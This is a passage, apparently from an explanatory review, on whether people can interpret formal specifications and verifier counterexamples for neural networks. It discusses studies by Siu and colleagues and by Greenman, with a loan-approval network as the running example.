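The capture-the-flag experiment tests the constraints in this field only indirectly. Its specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols and described movements over time, whereas "the bank declines everyone with an income below 0.25" has one condition. People would probably do much better with a rule this short, but it describes only part of the loan network, and the complete description needs three inequalities. Siu and colleagues also tested whether people could work out what a specification guarantees, not whether it helped them predict a trained model's decisions.

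Counterexamples might be easier to understand because they are single cases. The nearest evidence comes from a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, where participants had to consider every possible plan. Part of the difference may be because Greenman's participants all knew the logic and had only two answers to choose from. These participants also generally found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

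Engineers reading a verifier's counterexample have the harder task of working out what is wrong with the model, which none of these studies tested. A counterexample that consists of an income and a debt is easy to understand, but many image counterexamples look like random noise and give little indication of the cause.

Michel-Delétie and Sarker cite research on other kinds of explanation that also gives reason for caution. In one study, explanations improved collaboration with AI systems for novices but not necessarily for experts. In another, people working with an AI system decided faster but less accurately when it provided explanations.

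Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples alongside a specification, asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one, and training them to look for ways to break a rule. For the loan network, a bank could show the rule about incomes below 0.25 with the example of the applicant who gets the loan with an income of 0.255. The experiment tested none of these aids.
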